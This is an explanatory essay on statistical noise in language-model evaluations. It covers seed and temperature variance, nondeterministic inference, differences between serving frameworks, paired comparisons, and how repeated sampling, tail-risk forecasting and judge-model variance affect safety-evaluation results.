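Many developers of reasoning models have reported progress on exams about as small as the one in the example. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much such scores vary by chance. They ran nine open models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds. The benchmarks were MATH-500, with 500 questions, AMC 2023, with 40, and AIME 2024, with 30, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

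The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. If a model answers each question independently, the standard deviation on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, can't exceed 9.1 points, so the figure of 15 probably describes the gap between a model's best and worst runs. The largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 in the paper's main results is 8.9 points. With that much variation, a single run is nearly useless for comparing similar models, yet some developers had published scores based on one completion per question, while others had averaged 64 completions.

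Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs on each of the small exams. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, followed by models that other developers made from it with reinforcement learning. The number after each ± is the standard deviation of single-run scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
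|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15%, but the retest found no significant improvement. The researchers concluded that only DeepScaleR was robustly better than the original model across benchmarks. The gains on AIME 2024 fell within the range of the original model's scores across runs.

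That last comparison is a little harsh. It shows that a lucky run of the original could match the newer models, but averages of ten runs vary much less than single runs do. STILL-3 leads the original by 6.0 points on AIME 2024, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2 + 5.5^2}{10}} = 2.3$$

Chance variation in the answers is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, although the paper lists STILL-3 among the models that showed no significant improvement. On AIME 2025 the lead shrinks to 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers think gains that shrink on the newer exam are a sign of overfitting to the older one. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the choice of questions could also explain some of the difference.

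Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest of eleven ten-run averages on AIME 2024, one for each temperature, would typically be about five points above the lowest. A 15-point shift is too large to be due to chance alone. Accuracy was generally better at higher temperatures, which fits DeepSeek's warning against greedy decoding for these models, but it also varied more between runs.

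The evidence that hardware affects scores is weaker. One model's average on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and another's by up to 6. If each average came from ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five would typically differ by about four points by chance alone.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They used three runs for the larger benchmarks in their own study.

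### How often the better system wins

Another way to measure chance variation is by how often a single run of each system would rank the systems correctly. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran every configuration 30 times on six tasks. They compared ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and 12 models given the same simple prompts.

On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs. Someone who ran each strategy once would therefore have had almost a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one win. OpenAI's o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of head-to-head runs.

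If both strategies' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a 77% win rate means that the gap between their averages is about one standard deviation of a single run's score. Averaging three runs of each strategy would then put the better one ahead about 90% of the time, and averaging ten would do so about 99% of the time.

Potamitis and colleagues also measured how the uncertainty shrank as they added runs. The table gives the median width of the 95% confidence interval, in points:

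| Runs | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 5 | About 5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

These intervals show what to expect from rerunning the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The researchers also checked whether a system did better or worse overall in some runs than in others. These differences between runs explained only about 1% of the variance in scores for individual questions. Roughly a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after they accounted for the task, the system, the question and other measured factors. This suggests that chance mostly affects each question separately, which is why a benchmark with more questions has a steadier average.

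Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised average scores but barely changed the variation between runs. In a subset of the experiments, scores also varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

### Why T = 0 does not make results repeatable

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but rounding can still change the token scores slightly from one run to the next. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

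A model performs a great many such additions for each token. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from different text, and the two completions can diverge further.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the order of addition changes because a server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same batch always gives the same result, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The lab says that ordinary text generation is not affected by the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which is often given as the cause.

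The lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The lab then replaced the relevant operations with *batch-invariant* versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for running open-weight models, adopted the method. Someone who evaluates a commercial model over the internet can benefit only if the provider uses the method.

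On a large benchmark, the effect of chance variation on the average score can be small. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with greedy decoding on 6,596 differently worded versions of GSM8K questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally in both directions, so accuracy didn't shift systematically. Chance variation affects scores on small exams more. If each result had a 2% chance of changing, at least one would change in about 45% of reruns of a 30-question exam.

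### The same model in different software

Switching to another program for running the model can change a score much more than rerunning the same program. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five such programs with a sixth that served as the reference. They used the same weights, prompts and type of processor, set T = 0 and sent one request at a time. Most programs' scores on GSM8K were identical across 12 seeds, but scores differed between programs.

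The largest gap was for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. It scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. It scored 73.5% with LMDeploy and within 0.3 points of the reference with the other three programs. Each program gave the same score every time, so repeating the test with only one of them would not have revealed these differences.

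Pape and colleagues trace such gaps partly to rounding and partly to default settings that differ between programs. Evaluators can correct the defaults if they know about them.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested three models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters in five software frameworks. They compared each framework with a baseline that called the model directly, using six benchmarks and greedy decoding. The table shows the average size of the difference from the baseline, in points on a scale of 0 to 100:

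| Framework | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face pipeline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LangChain | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| vLLM | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Ollama | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

LangChain used the same copy of the model as the baseline, so the researchers attribute its differences to how it prepared the prompts. For Ollama, they couldn't separate the effects of prompt handling from those of converting the weights to another file format.

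A default setting seems a more likely cause of vLLM's difference on Qwen than rounding, which is the paper's explanation. A *repetition penalty* lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. By default, the baseline software applied one to Qwen but not to Llama or Gemma, while vLLM applied none. The greedy settings listed in the paper don't override these defaults. That would explain why vLLM matched the baseline almost perfectly on Llama and Gemma but differed on Qwen.

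The researchers estimate that the framework itself accounts for about 39% of the variance a user sees with every setting left at its default. They divided the variance between frameworks under greedy decoding, 0.00074, by the variance with default settings, 0.00190. They caution that the two parts of the variance may interact. The percentage also depends on how much the defaults differ, and here they differed greatly. vLLM stopped each answer after 16 tokens and the Hugging Face frameworks after 20, while Ollama had no limit.

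### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Setting T = 0 often makes results steadier, though it doesn't guarantee identical ones, and researchers disagree about whether steadiness is a good reason to use it. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend T = 0 with a fixed random seed unless the evaluator wants creative answers or needs to test a model's default settings. They tested six models on questions about compass directions, with up to 30 runs each. With their recommended settings, three runs were usually enough to predict the average of another three within a one-point range.

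Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose, because it changes the behaviour the evaluator is measuring. In Blackwell and colleagues' own results, for example, GPT-3.5's score on their larger benchmark rose from 55% with default settings to 59% with T = 0 and a fixed seed.

A score can also become steadier without becoming more informative. Suppose that the 30 questions in the earlier example were true/false questions that the model answers with one token. Greedy decoding would turn every 90% chance into a certain success and every 10% chance into a certain failure. The score would stop varying between runs, but the uncertainty from the choice of questions would rise from 7.3 points to 9.1. One sampled run has the same total uncertainty, so the evaluator would learn no more about the model's general ability from a greedy run.

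For one-token answers, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This removes the random variation from sampling answers without changing the temperature. When the model reasons before it answers, the evaluator has to average the scores of several sampled completions instead.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can remove much of the uncertainty by comparing them question by question. If a benchmark happens to contain hard questions, both models will score lower, but the difference between their scores will change much less.

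Suppose that model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 770, with one completion per question:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 720 | 80 |
| A wrong | 50 | 150 |

An evaluator who knows only the two totals has to treat the scores as independent. The standard error of the three-point difference is then 1.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to +6.6, so B could be the better model.

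With the results for each question, the evaluator can calculate a difference *d* for each one: +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.129}{1000}} = 0.011$$

This is 1.1 points, and the narrower confidence interval, from +0.8 to +5.2, excludes zero. The evaluator gets this extra precision without running anything again, but only if both models' results for each question are available, and published scores rarely include them.

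Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers, so it works best in combination with several runs. Suppose that two models both take the 30-question exam from the earlier example, and each question is equally hard for both. These are the standard errors of the difference between their scores, in points:

| Method | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the scores as independent | 12.9 | 10.6 |
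| Comparing question by question | 7.7 | 2.4 |

Ten runs barely reduce the standard error of an unpaired comparison, because most of its uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. In a paired comparison, ten runs cut the standard error by two-thirds. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because real models don't find exactly the same questions hard.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the benchmark and the precision the evaluator wants. As with draws of demonstrations, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Single runs of the 30-question exam have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so a standard error of 1 point requires about 30 runs. With the same mixture of difficulties, single runs of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so one run would be enough.

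Ten runs are a sensible minimum for an exam with only 30 questions, but comparing models with similar scores takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 19 runs of each model. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 120 runs of each.

If the aim is to measure general ability, extra runs stop being worthwhile much sooner. After ten runs of the 30-question exam, the total uncertainty is 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 7.3, so the remaining budget is better spent on new questions.

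## Temperature and repeated sampling in safety evaluations

Averaging over more completions makes a safety evaluation score more precise, but models with the same average can fail in different ways. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to two models, and each model complies 1% of the time on average. The first always complies with one particular request and never with the other 99, so its developer can find the gap and fix it. The second has a 1% chance of complying with each request each time it is sent, so someone who sends any one of them 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

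### How small rates add up

If each use of a model has a probability *p* of failing, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

This is the formula for pass@k, with a harmful output in place of a correct answer.

| Failure rate per use | 10 uses | 100 uses | 1,000 uses | 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
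| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The expected number of failures, *N* × *p*, is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They treat the expected number, one a day, as if it were also the probability of at least one. That probability is 63%, because about 37% of days would have no harmful outputs and some would have more than one.

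Real requests have different failure rates, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the failure rate of request *i*. One request can dominate the result. If 999 requests each have a one-in-a-million failure rate and one has a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one failure is 10.1%.

### What a clean test can rule out

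An evaluator who draws 300 independent samples and sees no failures might conclude that the model is safe. But a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass this test about 5% of the time. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives *p* = 0.99%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit for *n* clean samples is about 3/*n*, known as the *rule of three*. At a rate of 1%, a million similar uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean samples. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

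The limit applies only to what the evaluator sampled. Drawing 300 completions for one request gives a limit on the failure rate for that request. Drawing one completion for each of 300 randomly chosen requests gives a limit on the average rate for requests of that kind, but the rate for the worst of them could be much higher. Three hundred greedy completions of the same request are nearly identical, so they count as little more than one sample and give no limit on the failure rate at T = 1.

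Angell and colleagues tested how much an evaluation can miss by using a single greedy completion per request. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, first with greedy decoding and then with 10,000 samples per request at T = 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful output.

| Model | One greedy completion | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
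| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each have five requests in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's outputs.

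Ten thousand samples per request is too many for most evaluations, so the researchers also tested *importance sampling*. They drew outputs from an altered version of the model that produces harmful text more often, then corrected for the alteration. If *P* is the original model's probability of an output *x*, *Q* is the altered version's, and *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

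$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose 100 of 500 outputs from the altered model are harmful, and each of the 100 was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated failure rate for the original model is then 100 / (500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce an average of one failure in every 20 batches of 500. Angell and colleagues found that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from ordinary sampling. But it requires both models' probabilities, and it can miss harmful outputs that the altered model rarely produces.

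### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Users will send far more requests than a test contains, so their riskiest request is probably riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest test requests to the riskiest ones users will send. They estimate a failure probability for every test request, including those that have never produced a failure, and study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

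In an invented example, the riskiest request in a typical 100 has a failure probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−3</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 0.01% | Test |
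| 1,000 | 10<sup>−3</sup>, or 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>−2.25</sup>, or 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−1.69</sup>, or 2% | Forecast |

The researchers turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed each one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

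The forecast assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that the line stays straight. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it started with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low.

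They give two reasons why this can happen. The highest risks may grow faster than the line predicts, or later use may include a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. Extrapolating from the common requests cannot reliably correct for the second problem. A low forecast is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high forecast is of danger.

### Refusals that change from run to run

Most safety benchmarks record whether a model refuses a harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested whether one completion is enough to determine this. The study gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 completions as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label.

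| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because labels are more likely to differ among 20 completions than among five. If each completion for a request had a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, the labels would differ in 23% of sets of five but 64% of sets of 20. The reported percentages therefore depend on the number of samples as well as on the model.

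Many of the changes were also between refusal and partial compliance. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of those 112 requests, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore came from requests whose harm is debatable.

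Larsen also calculated how often a single completion's label matches the most common label among all 20 completions. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, the rate was 92.5%. When the comparison used only the five completions at the same temperature, the rate was 98.7% at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Using three completions at T = 1 raised agreement to 94.8%. All these figures are slightly too high because the tested completions also helped determine the most common label.

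The most common label is a questionable standard for safety anyway. In one of Larsen's examples, a request drew ten refusals, seven partial compliances and three full compliances, so it counts as refused because refusal was the most common label. By the stricter standard of never fully complying in 20 tries, the models failed on 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. The high agreement at T = 0 shows only that greedy completions resemble each other, and they may not predict what users will get at T = 1.

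At higher temperatures, models can refuse less consistently but still refuse most of the time. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled seven models at T = 2, using truncation samplers to keep the text coherent. When a model had refused a prompt under greedy decoding, it still refused in 91.9% of samples on average. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. If every refused prompt were equally likely to get a non-refusal, the figure would be about 57%, so the non-refusals must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts. Some of those prompts were harmless, so answering them was not a safety failure.

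### Why compliance can fall as temperature rises

In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, even though labels changed most often at that temperature. Larsen suggests that some completions had become too incoherent to help with the request. This is plausible because the study used no truncation sampler, and Llama 3.1 8B had already lost accuracy at T = 1 in La Rosa's tests. The judge also had no label for incoherent replies, so it could count them as refusals. Larsen didn't test this explanation, but the lower rate is still poor evidence that the models had become safer.

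A separate label for gibberish makes such cases visible. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used one when drawing 100 completions for each of 90 requests at T = 0. The choice of what to count as a failure greatly changed the comparison between two models:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
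| Harmful output | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful output or failure to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS's failure rate by the broadest definition fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8, while the rates of the other three models in the study changed little. Harmful outputs and failures to refuse made up only 1.7 points of GPT-OSS's rate at T = 0, so most of the five-point fall must have come from less gibberish. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that raising the temperature made the model refuse more reliably.

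Completions that never reach an answer can also be mistaken for refusals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of completions with an answer alongside the share of unsafe answers.

### The judge is a second sampled model

When a safety evaluation uses a language model as the judge, it samples from two models, each with its own temperature. If a label changes, the tested model may have behaved differently, or the judge may have labelled the same behaviour differently.

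Larsen identified some label changes caused by the judge by finding requests whose five completions at T = 0 were identical, character for character. Any difference between their labels must come from the judge, which ran at its provider's default temperature of 1.0. For Qwen2.5 7B, the labels differed on nine of 154 such requests, so the judge caused at least nine of the model's 81 label changes at T = 0, or 11%. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels differed on only one of 643 such requests, so the judge's inconsistency depends heavily on the replies it labels.

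Evaluators may sample a judge model's verdicts without realising it. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, a public safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Some replies near the boundary between pass and fail got conflicting verdicts in up to about half of 20 identical runs.

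Setting T = 0 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Even when Tamba forced the judge to take the most probable token every time, one or two of seven replies still got different verdicts, as expected from the rounding differences described earlier. All seven were borderline cases, so the result doesn't show how often verdicts change across a whole benchmark. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety judges changed their votes at T = 0 when comparing two completions. It notes that a changed vote may be reasonable if the two are about equally safe, and recommends averaging repeated verdicts.

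The largest of these experiments on judge temperature covers general questions, not safety. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare pairs of answers to 500 questions, ten times at each of six temperatures from 0.01 to 3. They measured how often a verdict matched a reference verdict, how often consecutive runs agreed, and how often the software couldn't read the verdict. Their causal analysis compared temperatures of 1.5 and above with lower ones:

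| Measure | Effect of the higher temperatures |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | Down 1 to 3 points |
| Consistency between runs | Down 10 to 17 points |
| Unreadable verdicts | Up 1 to 9 points |

The ranges cover different judges, prompts and grading methods. The analysis adjusts for those factors, but simple averages would give much the same answer because the researchers set the temperatures themselves and tested every combination. Few evaluators run a judge at a temperature of 1.5 or above, so comparing 0.01 with 1 is more useful. As temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, the two main judges' consistency fell by between 1 and 15 points, while their agreement with the reference never fell by more than six points and usually barely changed. Judges that explained their reasoning first were less consistent than those that gave only a verdict.

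A judge can thus be about as accurate on average at T = 1 as at T = 0, even though many individual verdicts change. These changes have little effect on a mean over thousands of replies, but they matter a great deal when whether a model passes depends on one verdict. Lowering the temperature also can't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time.

Consistent mistakes are especially serious when failures are rare. If a judge misses a share *m* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, the failure rate that the evaluator sees is

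$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

If 0.1% of replies are harmful, a judge that misses 10% of harmful replies and flags 1% of safe ones will flag about 1.1% of all replies, and more than nine in ten of those will be safe. Human reviewers could remove these false positives by reading every flagged reply, but they would also have to read a sample of the unflagged replies to look for harmful ones the judge missed.

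Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer accept a temperature setting, so an evaluator who uses one as a judge can only repeat its verdicts and average them. Repeating verdicts on the same replies has limited value, however. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies to a request are clearly harmful, 80% are clear refusals, and the judge flags the remaining 10% half the time. These are the standard deviations of the measured failure rate, in percentage points:

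| Replies | Verdicts per reply | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 8.0 |

Sampling ten more replies and judging each once reduces the uncertainty more than collecting 90 extra verdicts on the original ten replies. Each new reply also gives the evaluator another chance to see a rare failure.

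## Choosing, controlling and reporting the settings

An evaluator comparing several models can give them all identical settings, use the settings that each provider recommends, or tune the settings for each model on questions outside the test. Reasonable choices can rank the same models differently. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models compared Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU in two ways:

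| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought, with a voting rule tuned for each model | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The voting rule used the majority answer if enough of the 32 completions agreed, and the greedy answer otherwise. Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions outside the test. The two models were tested in roughly the same way within each row, yet GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in one row and trails by 2.7 in the other. Google's launch announcement compared 90.0% from one row with 86.4% from the other.

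### Identical, recommended or tuned

Identical settings are easy to reproduce and give evaluators little room to favour one model. They work best for comparing closely related models, such as a model before and after further training. With unrelated models, the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness, and an output limit that one model never reaches can cut off many of another's answers.

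Recommended settings are usually closer to what users get, and they avoid known faults, such as the loops that greedy decoding can cause in DeepSeek's R1 models. But providers recommend different amounts of computation for different models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 uses high reasoning effort by default and costs $40 per million output tokens, while Opus 5.5 uses medium effort and costs $20. Comparing them at their defaults therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of its effort level. Running each model at several effort levels and plotting its score against cost would help separate these effects. It would also expose a provider that had raised its default effort mainly to do well on benchmarks.

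Tuned settings give scores closest to what a skilled user could get from each model. Tuning takes the most resources, because the evaluator needs spare questions and many extra runs. The result also depends on the evaluator's skill, so a low score may only mean that the evaluator didn't find a good prompt.

The best policy depends on the aim of the evaluation:

| Aim | Settings |
|---|---|
| See what ordinary users get | The defaults of the product they use |
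| Measure the effect of further training | Identical before and after, ideally at more than one setting |
| Compare models at their best | Tuned, with the same budget for each model |
| Choose a model for a product | Tuned within the product's limits on cost and waiting time |
| Find out whether a model could help an attacker | Tuned at least as hard as a capable attacker would |

Under any of these policies, a comparison needs the same questions, the same grading standard and the same metric for every model.

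### How tuning biases a comparison

Suppose two models are equally good, and scores from single benchmark runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer of one model tries several settings that make no real difference and publishes its highest score, but runs the rival model only once.

| Settings tried on the developer's model | Average apparent lead | Chance of appearing better |
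|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 67% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 83% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 91% |
| 50 | 4.5 points | 98% |

The last column follows from symmetry. With ten settings there are 11 runs in all, each equally likely to score highest, and the rival comes out ahead only if its single run is the best of the 11.

Choosing the settings on one set of questions and measuring the score on another removes this bias, because a setting that scored highest by luck has no advantage on new questions. It doesn't remove the advantage of searching more settings for one model than for another. If the developer finds a prompt that really adds 4 points to its own model's score, the gain will carry over to new questions, but the rival might have gained just as much from a similar search. Evaluators should therefore try the same number of settings on each model and publish that number.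 Even then, a list of prompts that somebody wrote while working with one model may suit that model best.

A small set of tuning questions can't identify small gains. With 100 questions like those in the earlier 30-question exam, a single run has a standard deviation of 3 points, so two settings whose true scores differ by 2 points will often appear in the wrong order. A set this size can still reveal a setting at which the model loops, writes gibberish or reaches its length limit, because those faults can lower the score by 20 points or more. For exams as small as the AIME, questions from earlier years can be used for tuning, though a model may have seen them in training.

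### Settings that evaluators can no longer change

Several leading models no longer let users choose a temperature, so evaluators can't tune it or set it to the same value for every model. The table draws on Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* and Google Cloud's Gemini migration guide.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning effort | Other lost options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic says to omit them; some values return an error | High by default; users can't turn thinking off | Starting the model's reply |
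| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unsupported; OpenAI says to omit them | OpenAI tells users of "none" or "minimal" to choose "low" | Token log-probabilities |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Google says to remove them | Medium by default; "minimal" returns an error | Starting the model's reply; several completions per request |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | Google says to remove them | High by default; "minimal" returns an error | The same as for Carbon and Argon |

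AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the values that Amazon's cloud service accepts for the previous Claude model. Temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and a request can't specify both. Anthropic advises leaving out both settings for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

GPT-6.2 also doesn't provide log-probabilities, so evaluators can't use likelihood scoring on it or apply Miller's method of scoring a one-token answer by its probability. Starting the reply with "The answer is" was the most forceful way Lei and colleagues found to make a model answer directly, but evaluators can't do this with Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

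Prompting a model to answer directly has also become less reliable. Anthropic found that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from thinking, but didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. If an evaluator reuses such a prompt with a small output limit, Fable 5.2 may reach the limit while still thinking and return no answer.

Some models ignore custom sampling settings without returning an error. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k, according to a release note from Google Cloud. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that requests with these settings will succeed but the settings will have no effect. A researcher could therefore report "T = 0" in good faith when the model had sampled every completion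 at some other temperature.

Effort settings can be ignored in the same way. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its `reasoning.effort` setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although `verbosity` did control effort. Anyone who used `reasoning.effort` to compare low and high effort on these models was running the default effort both times. The same script would now compare the two levels.

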